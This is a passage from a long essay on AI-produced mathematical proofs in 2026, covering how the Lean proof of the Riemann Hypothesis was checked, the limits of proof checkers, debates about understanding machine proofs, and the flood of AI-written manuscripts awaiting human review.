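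Alpöge used Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis rather than writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before his proof existed, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the argument. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

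The definition excludes s = 1, although Riemann's claim has no such exception. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there. Excluding the point ensures that this choice makes no difference. Such oddities are common in formal mathematics, and they are a good reason for experts in both number theory and Lean to read the statement, because a number theorist might not know that the condition is needed and a programmer might not know whether it is harmless.

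The statement fits on one line, but it mentions the zeta function, whose definition depends on other definitions, and someone has to check them all. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that experts had carefully vetted the statement. The definitions have also been used in other proofs. Loeffler and Stoll's project included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, … contain infinitely many primes. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions of the functions involved had been badly wrong. Sutherland also tested whether he could use Alpöge's theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistake in the definition of zeta would probably show up when someone tried to derive a claim stated in different terms.

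The remaining task was to check that Alpöge's library proved Mathlib's statement. Reading the last line of the code was not enough, because a Lean file can redefine notation and make a familiar-looking line mean something else. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a function of con-leche, compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical.

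Sutherland ran con-leche's comparison on all five main theorems. Some of them concern a generalized version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider classes to which mathematicians hope to extend it. The joint statement certifies only Riemann's original claim.

On the day of the release, Freedom Bunker reported that no outside mathematician had vouched for the result, and Hindustan Times expected that checking the statement of the hypothesis and looking for hidden assumptions would take weeks. These checks took about a day, largely because Mathlib already contained the statement. On 25 November, one press report still said that no one outside had confirmed the statement, but it appears to have been out of date, since the joint statement had certified this four days earlier.

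### What people still have to trust

People could audit the statement, the definitions behind it and the checkers, all of which are far shorter than the proof. No one audited the proof itself, so people's confidence in its 17 million lines depends on how well they audited those other parts.

Kernels are small, but they have bugs. The most serious bugs allow a proof of False, because the kernel can then certify anything. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that work on that checker exposed one such bug, which developers then fixed. The link blog skybrian quotes an account of another. Lean lets users define new types of object, and when one type was nested inside another in a certain way, the kernel dropped the parts of the definition that seemed to do nothing, without checking them first. Someone could put nonsense there and get a proof of False accepted. A program could trigger the bug by sending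 its definition straight to the kernel, but ordinary Lean code could not, because an earlier stage of Lean caught the nonsense. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

This is why it helps to have several kernels. Hindustan Times points out that programmers have written versions in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs.

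That is nearly right, but it leaves out the definitions and may understate the chance of a shared failure. Separately written programs can be wrong about the same files. According to skybrian, Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both wrongly accepted a repository on the Collatz conjecture, another famous unsolved problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly accepting a given proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three wrongly accept it is 1 in a million. But their programmers all work from the same description of Lean's logic. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this logic contains a contradiction that the proof uses, that possibility accounts for almost all the remaining risk, and a fourth or fifth checker would hardly reduce it.

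Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this problem. According to the joint statement, each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. These formal proofs assume that set theory contains no contradiction, as most mathematicians already do. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but the joint statement does not.) Something has to check the proofs about the checkers too, but a flaw would now have to affect both a checker and the proof that it is sound, which is much less likely than an ordinary programming mistake.

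A proof about a checker covers its code, but not the compiler that translates the code or the processor that runs it. A random hardware fault would be more likely to make a checker reject a good step than accept a bad one, and it would not recur on dozens of machines. A compiler bug could recur, so it helps to use checkers written in several languages, though their compilers sometimes share components.

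The checkers also rely on the program that produces the export. If it garbled part of the proof, the checkers would probably reject the result. If they accepted it anyway, the garbled version would still be a valid proof of whatever statement the file contained. The dangerous error would be one that changed the statement, but both comparison tools would have had to miss it. The export also offers some protection because it contains nothing that can run. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious file might interfere with the check.

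### Does a checker's verdict give people knowledge?

Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the chance of anything odd was about zero. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". These are judgements, like the Kepler referees' 99% certainty, but in Alpöge's case programs checked every step, and the remaining doubt is about the programs and the definitions.

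The Clay Mathematics Institute has a different standard for awarding its million-dollar prize. A solution must be published, at least two more years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The wait makes sense for a proof that people read, because it gives them time to find mistakes. For this proof, it would add little reason to think the result correct, except perhaps by giving programmers time to find more bugs in the kernels.

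The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue that people can gain knowledge, even a priori knowledge, from a checked proof of this kind. Tymoczko denied that people could know the four-colour theorem a priori. Duede and Davey accept Burge's defence of Appel and Haken's program but do not extend it to an AI model, whose output alone would not give anyone a priori knowledge. They think that attaching a proof checker solves this problem, because the checker does what a human checker does, only faster. People can therefore rely on it even if the model is opaque and the proof is too long to survey.

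A 2025 paper on language models and the future of mathematics takes the opposite view, that checking does not repair the justification. This view has some merit if being justified means having the mathematical reasons for the theorem, because a checker does not give its user those reasons. The user has reasons to trust some software, which puts her in the position of Hardwig's B.

But a good check still works when the source is unreliable. Suppose a woman dreams that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The dream gives her no reason to believe it, but once she has done the multiplication, it no longer matters where the idea came from. If she uses a calculator instead, most people would still say that she knows the answer. Someone who runs a sound checker on Claude's proof is in a similar position, though the calculation is far longer. Anyone who denies that this person knows the theorem would have to explain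 why the calculator is different, or else deny that people know many of the things we ordinarily say they know.

The claim that this knowledge is a priori is harder to defend. Burge's argument holds only where people have no reason for doubt, and past kernel bugs are a reason for doubt. In November, people overcame that doubt partly through experience, by finding that several programs agreed and that dozens of computers produced the same file. Duede and Davey could reply that this evidence only removes the doubt, and that the justification still comes from the checker's reasoning. That is a fair description of someone who knows what a kernel does and which steps it checks, but not of a newspaper reader, who has only the word of the people who ran the checker.

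What a person knew also depended on which checks she had heard about. Someone who accepted the theorem on 20 November only because the files compiled would have been right partly by luck, since files with a smuggled proof of False can compile too. Two days later she could have learned about the replay, the axioms, the independent checkers and the comparison with Mathlib's statement, and being right would have depended much less on luck.

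Alpöge also had to rely on the checker. Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing, but Alpöge had much the same reasons to believe the parts of the proof that Claude worked out as any mathematician who downloaded and ran the files.

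## From checked code to an explanation of the Riemann proof

Alpöge relied on the checker because he did not understand all of his own proof. Hindustan Times reports that he based his account of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary, and that he promised to learn the argument and "to write it properly". The length of the proof was also unclear. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* treated his figure of 250,000 pages as the length of a real draft, but WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called the figure a joke.

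The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code but left the explanation to others. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, they said in a joint statement that they expected mathematicians to discuss and explain the new results.

### What Alpöge could explain

Alpöge did understand the plan. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reprints a passage in which Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof, which settled a similar question about equations in finite number systems.

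Stepanov wanted to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions such an equation can have. A polynomial of degree 30 has at most 30 zeros, counting repeated zeros each time, so (x − 1)³ has three zeros at x = 1. If you can build a polynomial of degree 30 that has at least a triple zero at every solution of the equation, then the equation has at most ten solutions. Making the zeros repeat more often without raising the degree gives a stricter limit.

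Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from a simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to try chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would have some of the effect of a repeated zero. The chain length Claude suggested astonished Alpöge most. To estimate a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a million links for the primes up to a trillion.

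A number theorist can learn from this where to look, but not why a million theta lifts should behave as the proof requires. Alpöge thought better explanations would come soon, writing that his intuition was that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

### Deleting lines and rewriting the argument

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude published a proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. The Czech site Root.cz reports that it keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks. The group also published a version of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be easier to read.

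Deleting unnecessary lines can shorten a proof only so far, because even a very roundabout proof may need every line it has. The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 is again an example. Adding them one at a time takes 99 additions, and leaving one out makes the total wrong, so a deletion program would find nothing to remove. Gauss's method is much shorter because it uses a different idea, which nobody could reach by deleting additions.

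Deleting code is also risky in Lean. Some commands search the library for facts that the code never mentions by name, so removing a line that looks unused can break a proof elsewhere.

Hindustan Times reports that by 24 November Alpöge had admitted that his code was "full of garbage", and that he expected most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone found a simpler route. Rewriting can provide such a route. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* says that the revision went beyond cleaning up the code, and that Claude wrote both the new Lean code and the accompanying explanations.

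People could let Claude rewrite the code freely because the new version only had to prove the same five theorems and pass the checkers, but no such check exists for the explanations.

The shortest version is harder to follow than the readable one, which is about four times as long. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that the short version's writers got it down to 76,000 lines by "golfing", a programmers' term for squeezing code into as little space as possible. The readable version has about 300,000 lines of code, or 477,000 lines by heise online's count, which includes comments and blank lines. At ten seconds a line, the code would take about 833 hours to read, or five months of full-time work. The original would have taken 24 years. One determined person who reads Lean fluently could now read the whole proof, though the hard lines would take far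 more than ten seconds each.

### Fifteen steps and two long expositions

Most number theorists would rather read mathematics than code. Michael Rubinstein, who had repeated the checks on the original, wrote an account that explains the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, the proof connects the distribution of primes to elliptic curves (a family of cubic equations), to a special symmetry of some of these curves, and to theta functions. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible and then show that they cannot be very large.

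A simple case shows why those two properties conflict. A whole number that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 must be 0. Divisibility here seems to correspond to repeated zeros in Stepanov's proof, and size to degree. This conflict eventually produces the estimates that involve the 1/2 in Riemann's hypothesis.

An outline like this gives mathematicians the start of an overview, or what Secco and Pereira call global surveyability, but it leaves out a great deal. Each of the 15 steps stands for about 5,000 lines on average, even in the compact proof.

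Two much longer texts, both of which appeared within about ten days of the release, are meant to fill the gap. A project called rh-lean-roadmap published an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155. At ten pages a day, which is fast for unfamiliar mathematics, Naskręcki's would take nearly four months to read. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had told WIRED that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

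According to Root.cz, AI did a significant part of the work on both expositions, and no human had yet independently reviewed either in full. Mistakes could remain in the difficult chapters until somebody reads them closely. Even a seminar doesn't guarantee a close reading, since the error in Voevodsky's lemma went unnoticed in several.

### Should Alpöge have waited?

Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should have done this work before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told *Nature* that the release was "garbled", and said Alpöge should first have prepared an exposition that people could follow.

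The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge in a blog post on 23 November. He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but one contains a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times, Calegari argued that Alpöge had found that book and brought it out for others to read, and had never presented himself as its author in the usual way. Calegari thought mathematicians could now start the real work on the hypothesis.

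The library image is a good answer to the charge that Alpöge took credit for understanding he lacked, since he had said openly which parts he could not explain. It is a weaker answer to Granville, because a library of every possible book also contains a clear exposition of the same proof, and Granville could say that Alpöge should have looked for that too.

The events of the following week support both of them. Sernau works at Anthropic and used Claude, so the company could probably have produced the shorter proof before the announcement by delaying it a few days. But Rubinstein and Naskręcki do not work there, and they could begin only when the files were public. If Alpöge had kept the proof private until he understood it all, he would have kept it from people who might understand it sooner. The best argument for Conrad's view is that an author should be able to answer questions about his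 proof. Terence Tao of UCLA was somewhat reassured that there was a human author to consult, but this author could add little to what was in the files about the parts that Claude worked out.

### What mathematicians wanted from a proof

Hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so the news that it was true changed few minds. James Maynard of Oxford told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but that "we really wanted to know why it was true". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof didn't answer that question at all.

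Knowing that the Riemann Hypothesis is true is useful even without understanding why. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and a correct proof removes that condition from all of them. For example, people can now use Schoenfeld's limit on the error in the prime-counting formula without assuming the hypothesis, whether or not they understand theta lifts.

Tao had expected more. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, he said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are pretty sure a solution will need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he told an audience at Caltech that blindly optimizing for solved problems was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. After Alpöge's announcement,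 Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared it to strip-mining a landscape, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

He feared losing the related knowledge that people gain while looking for a proof. Defector makes a similar argument about conjectures. Mathematicians who struggle with an old problem come up with new ones and learn which methods are promising, so if a machine settles the old problem in a few weeks, new ones may stop appearing. This is plausible for problems that machines solve before people have spent much time on them. It's less convincing for the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had already struggled with for 167 years.

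Rubinstein's account also suggests that the proof may contain the kind of connection between areas that Tao was hoping for in March, in this case a link between the primes and elliptic curves with extra symmetry. If the link holds up as described, mathematicians will have learned something from the proof. But they will have learned it by studying the proof afterwards, which is slower than learning it while searching for a proof, and they will never make some of the failed attempts that would have taught them other things.

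William Thurston described the ideal behind these complaints in 1994, when he wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". By that standard, the 17 million lines achieved very little on the day Alpöge posted them.

Thurston's own career shows the opposite danger. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that two critics, Jaffe and Quinn, used one of his theorems about three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight without a complete enough proof. Such a result can become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration", because nobody can safely build on it and nobody gets much credit for finishing it. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. The two kinds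 used to go together because no person could write a very complicated logical proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. In September, discussing an OpenAI result on fluids, De Toffoli and Duede argued that a certified answer is not a solution until people also have an intelligible proof.

In November mathematicians had an example of each problem. They could rely on the conclusion of the Lean proof, but they couldn't discuss its ideas with a person who had come up with them. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. People can discuss the ideas in that proof with Masullo, but they can't yet rely on its conclusion. His manuscript is about 940 pages long, and thezvi reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

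Masullo's manuscript is also relevant to whether Claude's proof deprived mathematicians of any understanding. If he can fill the gaps, mathematicians may have been within a few years of a proof that a person could explain. They would lose that explanation only if Masullo and his colleagues stopped working on it because the question was settled, and the Lean code doesn't prevent them from continuing.

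### A rule that every proof must be readable

One proposed remedy is to require every proof to have a human-readable projection, a version in ordinary mathematical language that corresponds to the formal proof. The people who announce a result would then have to explain it. At present that work often falls to others, and Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

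The rule depends on what counts as readable. If any text in ordinary language counts, a 250,000-page printout would satisfy the rule, and so would the machine-written summary that Alpöge thought might make no sense. Requiring a short text doesn't help much. Heule and his colleagues could describe their computer search for colourings clearly in one page, and readers still wouldn't know why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

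A stricter rule would require a readable account of why the theorem is true. That would exclude the colouring result, even though a program has checked it. The four-colour theorem would be a borderline case, since people can follow only part of its proof.

A readable proof can still be wrong, as Kempe's short, clear proof was, so the rule could only supplement a formal check.

The rule is therefore a poor test of whether to accept a theorem or let someone publish it. It works better as a test of whether a problem is finished in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, provided someone other than the author has read the explanation and can answer questions about it. Under that version, the Riemann Hypothesis was certified by 21 November, but mathematicians were still working on the solution at the end of the month.

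### Learning from an explanation that AI wrote

A small precedent suggests that people may be able to get understanding from a readable version written by an AI system. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved a version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI tool translated the proof into Lean. Several people then used AI tools to turn the formal proof back into prose, fill gaps and connect it to earlier research. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Tao found the text clunky but clear enough to follow the main ideas. He thought a later version, after a few rounds of editing, was close to the standard of a research paper.

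That proof was far shorter and easier than the Riemann proof, and people who knew the subject could judge the prose. Cohn, writing in September, thought that AI models were still much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. He says they often produce "math slop", which may be correct and even original but is needlessly complicated and painful to read. People often write such drafts too, he says, but they try hard to improve them.

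Cohn also says that no one can acquire a deep understanding passively, even from an excellent teacher. Readers have to question, reconstruct and explore the ideas for themselves. As an example of what happens otherwise, he cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about how adding whole numbers affects their prime factors. Even if the proof is valid, the wider mathematical community has not been able to understand it fully, and it has had less influence than a proof of such a famous conjecture should.

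This is a reason to doubt that 1,155 pages will restore understanding merely by existing, but not a reason to think that AI authorship makes understanding impossible. People learn from textbooks whose authors are dead and can't answer questions, and the reader still has to do the work Cohn describes. But the reader of an AI-written text can't assume that anyone has understood the argument as written, so she may spend a week on an obscure paragraph and find that it contains nothing to understand.

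She also has to know whether the explanation matches the proof. Suppose she reads that every chain has a size below some limit. This might mean that each chain has its own limit, which could be trivial, or that a single limit works for all of them, which could be the hardest step in the argument. An author writing in Lean has to choose between these readings, but an English sentence can be ambiguous, and a reader who picks the wrong reading will think she has understood something the proof doesn't establish.

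The two long expositions let readers connect the argument to the machine-checked proof. Where a passage corresponds to a theorem in Lean, a person can compare the two statements and leave the proof to the checker. This is much less work than auditing 76,000 lines. But the checker can't confirm claims that can't be stated in Lean, such as that one lemma is central to the argument or that a construction is natural.

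Another way to test the prose would be to ask people who have never seen the original code to formalize it. If they succeeded without inventing major steps, the text would contain a real proof. It might be a different proof from Claude's, but that would hardly matter to someone who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true.

People can also test their understanding by using the method on a new problem. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to Dedekind zeta functions, which extend Riemann's function from the ordinary whole numbers to certain larger number systems. An independent check published the next day found that the code compiled and assumed exactly three outside results as axioms, as Axiom Math had disclosed. Somebody still had to confirm that those axioms matched the published theorems they were meant to represent. If an axiom were even slightly stronger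 than its theorem, it might be false, and the extension would then prove nothing.

Even if the extension is correct, it doesn't show that anyone understands the method, because an AI system could have adapted the code without any person understanding it better than Alpöge understood the original. It would be stronger evidence of understanding if a mathematician who had read Naskręcki's text could explain, without looking at it, why the chain needs √X links and what would go wrong with a shorter one.

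## Hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers and few people to check them

Mathematicians could share the work of explaining the Riemann proof because it was a single proof that many of them wanted to understand. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts at once, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The difficulty with these was the number of papers rather than the length of any one of them.

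### What OpenAI released

The 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This is why some reports give 372 results and others more than 700. Understanding AI gives a count of 706 without explaining it. OpenAI withdrew only three manuscripts in the first days, too few to account for the difference from 722.

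OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If there is one main result per family, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification, which may be a different count. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

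The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

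The 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the others had been read closely. Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the log of checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that he also suspects there are more errors to find.

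Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose it failed on 3,600 and, for 2% of those, wrote a wrong proof convincing enough to publish. The release would then contain 72 wrong results and 400 right ones, so about 15% of the published results would be wrong even though the model rarely wrote such proofs. A Lean check would catch most of them, but more than half of the main results had not been checked this way.

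### Thirty-one years of reading

If an expert needs two weeks to check a paper, checking 722 papers takes 1,444 weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 31 years of work for one person, or about one year for 31 people who could each check any of the papers.

Nobody can read all of the papers, because they range from algebra to theoretical computer science. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Spending two weeks on each of the seven would take him 14 weeks, almost a third of his working year. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

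Lean proofs reduce the amount of checking. Setting the companion papers aside, experts would need about 9.4 years to check the 216 main results without a Lean proof. Someone must still read the formal statements of the other 156 to see whether they match the claims, which adds about 1.4 years at two days each. The total is roughly 11 years instead of 31. Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI. That would also have given readers fewer and more reliable papers to start with.

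Experts can eventually check a fixed number of papers, but if new ones arrive faster than they can check them, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose checking a paper takes 80 hours, or two working weeks, and 100 experts each set aside four weeks a year. Together they can check 200 papers. If 722 papers arrive each year, 522 go unchecked, and after three years the backlog is 1,566. With twice as many experts, the backlog would still grow by 322 papers a year, and it would take 361 experts to keep up. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and a company can add computers much faster than universities can train number theorists.

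Results can also go out of date before people have read them. The October release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n·log(n) steps for n data points, and the new one lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI published nine more papers, one of which lowered the power to about 0.5 and claimed a matching limit on how far methods of a certain kind can go, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An expert who had spent those seven weeks studying the October method might have learned useful ideas from it, but the result would have been out of date by the time she finished.

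### Navier–Stokes and Valiant's conjecture

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether their solutions always remain well behaved. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the problem, though Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes the claim as covering only one case. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge. The Information Age article reports that the two men accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

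Both sides in this dispute relied on Lean. Buckmaster released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth, on a variant of the equations, because its check had not finished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written it up in a form people could follow. Waiting for the checker is a good way to avoid false claims, but it rewards whoever finishes the code first and leaves the explanation until later, when there may be another proof to read. On 20 November, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Alpöge released the Riemann proof on the same day, and it got most of the attention.

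Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 table, each combines more than six billion products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions, but it depends on the minus signs. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, and that the number of steps it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book on a related problem called P versus NP, called the proof the year's most important result in its field "for now".

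Anthropic's version runs to about 70 pages, with some 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Root.cz reports that it passed three independently written checkers. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's statement that "no human mathematician has checked the proof". Anthropic also warned that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper. For the Riemann proof, people could compare the formal statement with one experts had already written for Mathlib. When a proof comes with new definitions, somebody has to read those too. A second proof from a rival company makes the theorem more credible, but anyone who wants to know why the theorem holds then has a second argument to study.

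Kommersant's *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* reports that by 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least twelve claimed proofs. The article takes this count from a website, MLQ.ai, and doesn't list the twelve. The count is hard to reconcile with the three checkers that accepted Anthropic's proof, unless "confirmed" means a public endorsement like the joint statement on the Riemann proof. In that case, the count would show little about how many of the other eleven are correct, only that the volunteers who did so much work on the most famous problem had not yet done the same for the rest.

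### A counterexample that people took up

Mathematicians had responded very differently to a single result in May, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, every point away from the edge has four partners at that distance. If you shrink the grid until points that were √65 apart are one unit apart, each point far enough from the edge has 16 partners, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids of this kind, and he offered $300, later $500, for a proof or disproof. The model found arrangements that do much better than these grids.

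The Washington Post (2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called the disproof a "spectacular solution". Using the argument in new work would show that people understood it, which praise doesn't. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof had already inspired further developments. The company has an interest in saying so, but outsiders can check the claim by reading the later papers.

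It helped that the result was a construction, which people could study and try to improve, and that it was released alone. OpenAI's next batch, on 1 August, contained only ten results, each with a Lean proof, in 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). At two weeks each, checking them would take 20 weeks of expert time, which mathematicians can easily find. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that no human seemed to have understood "just about *any* of these proofs yet". That was inevitable after one day, but it will remain true of many of the proofs if nobody chooses to read them.

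### When good writing stops being evidence

Mathematicians have never read everything carefully. They decide what to read closely partly by how it is written, but Terence Tao told Live Science that "AI has broken that signal". A terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, he said, and would emphasize the wrong things.

Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, of which 20 are sound. If 16 of the sound papers and 4 of the unsound ones are well written, she can read just the 20 well-written papers, 80% of which are sound. Now suppose AI makes the unsound papers as polished as the sound ones, so that 64 of the 80 unsound papers are well written. She then has to read 80 well-written papers to find the same 16 sound ones, and a well-written paper is no more likely to be sound than one she picks at random.

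Bad writing is also a less reliable sign that a proof is wrong than it used to be. The October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for years and is married to Aaronson, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask another OpenAI model, Astra, to piece together two of its central claims from statements scattered throughout the text. Yet the proof has a Lean certificate, so it is probably correct. Information Age describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Editors who reject papers for bad writing now risk rejecting a correct proof of a famous conjecture.

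Tao thinks requiring AI systems to write their proofs in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong arguments. A Lean certificate is a much better sign of correctness than good prose. But readers could once also take good prose as a sign that the author had understood the argument and that they might understand it too, which they can't infer from a certificate.

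### Are experts worth more when understanding is scarce?

The economist Filipe Campante argues that all this could make mathematicians more valuable. He bases this on an experiment he ran with three colleagues and the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They asked some readers to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, and showed a control group only real pictures, without mentioning AI. The first group ended up trusting the news from many outlets less, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, but they visited its site more and were more likely to remain subscribers. Campante concludes that when it becomes harder to tell what is true, people value any source that can help them, even if they trust it less than before. He expects the same for experts who can work out what an AI system has done.

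The experiment is good evidence about newspapers, but the analogy with mathematics is weaker than Campante suggests. Mathematicians can check any formalized proof by machine, whereas readers of the *Süddeutsche* had no machine that could settle whether a picture was real. The formalized proofs include OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Campante's example of a claim that people struggle to verify. If a company can check a proof with Lean, it has less reason to pay a mathematician to do it.

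His argument works better for the jobs a checker can't do, such as reading definitions, deciding which of 372 results matter and explaining why they hold. There is some demand for this work, since OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and programmes on understanding major AI results. But AI systems may learn to do these jobs too, and Moshkovitz already needed an AI system to understand a paper in her own speciality.

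Even if an hour of an expert's time becomes more valuable, mathematicians as a group may not benefit. People may badly want someone to explain the Riemann proof but not care about the 300th result in the October release. A few well-known experts would then be in great demand, while most of the backlog would stay unread. A more direct test than newspaper subscriptions would be whether universities and companies hire more people to read and explain these proofs, and whether they still do so after the results leave the news.

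## Software libraries that nobody reads in full

A common reply to worries about unread proofs is that programmers have had the same problem for decades. Someone who writes a shopping app depends on thousands of files she has never opened, and few people would call her irrational. Perhaps mathematicians can likewise build on proofs they haven't read. Programmers have relied on unread code for long enough to show when such trust is reasonable and how it goes wrong.

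### Knowing what code does without knowing how

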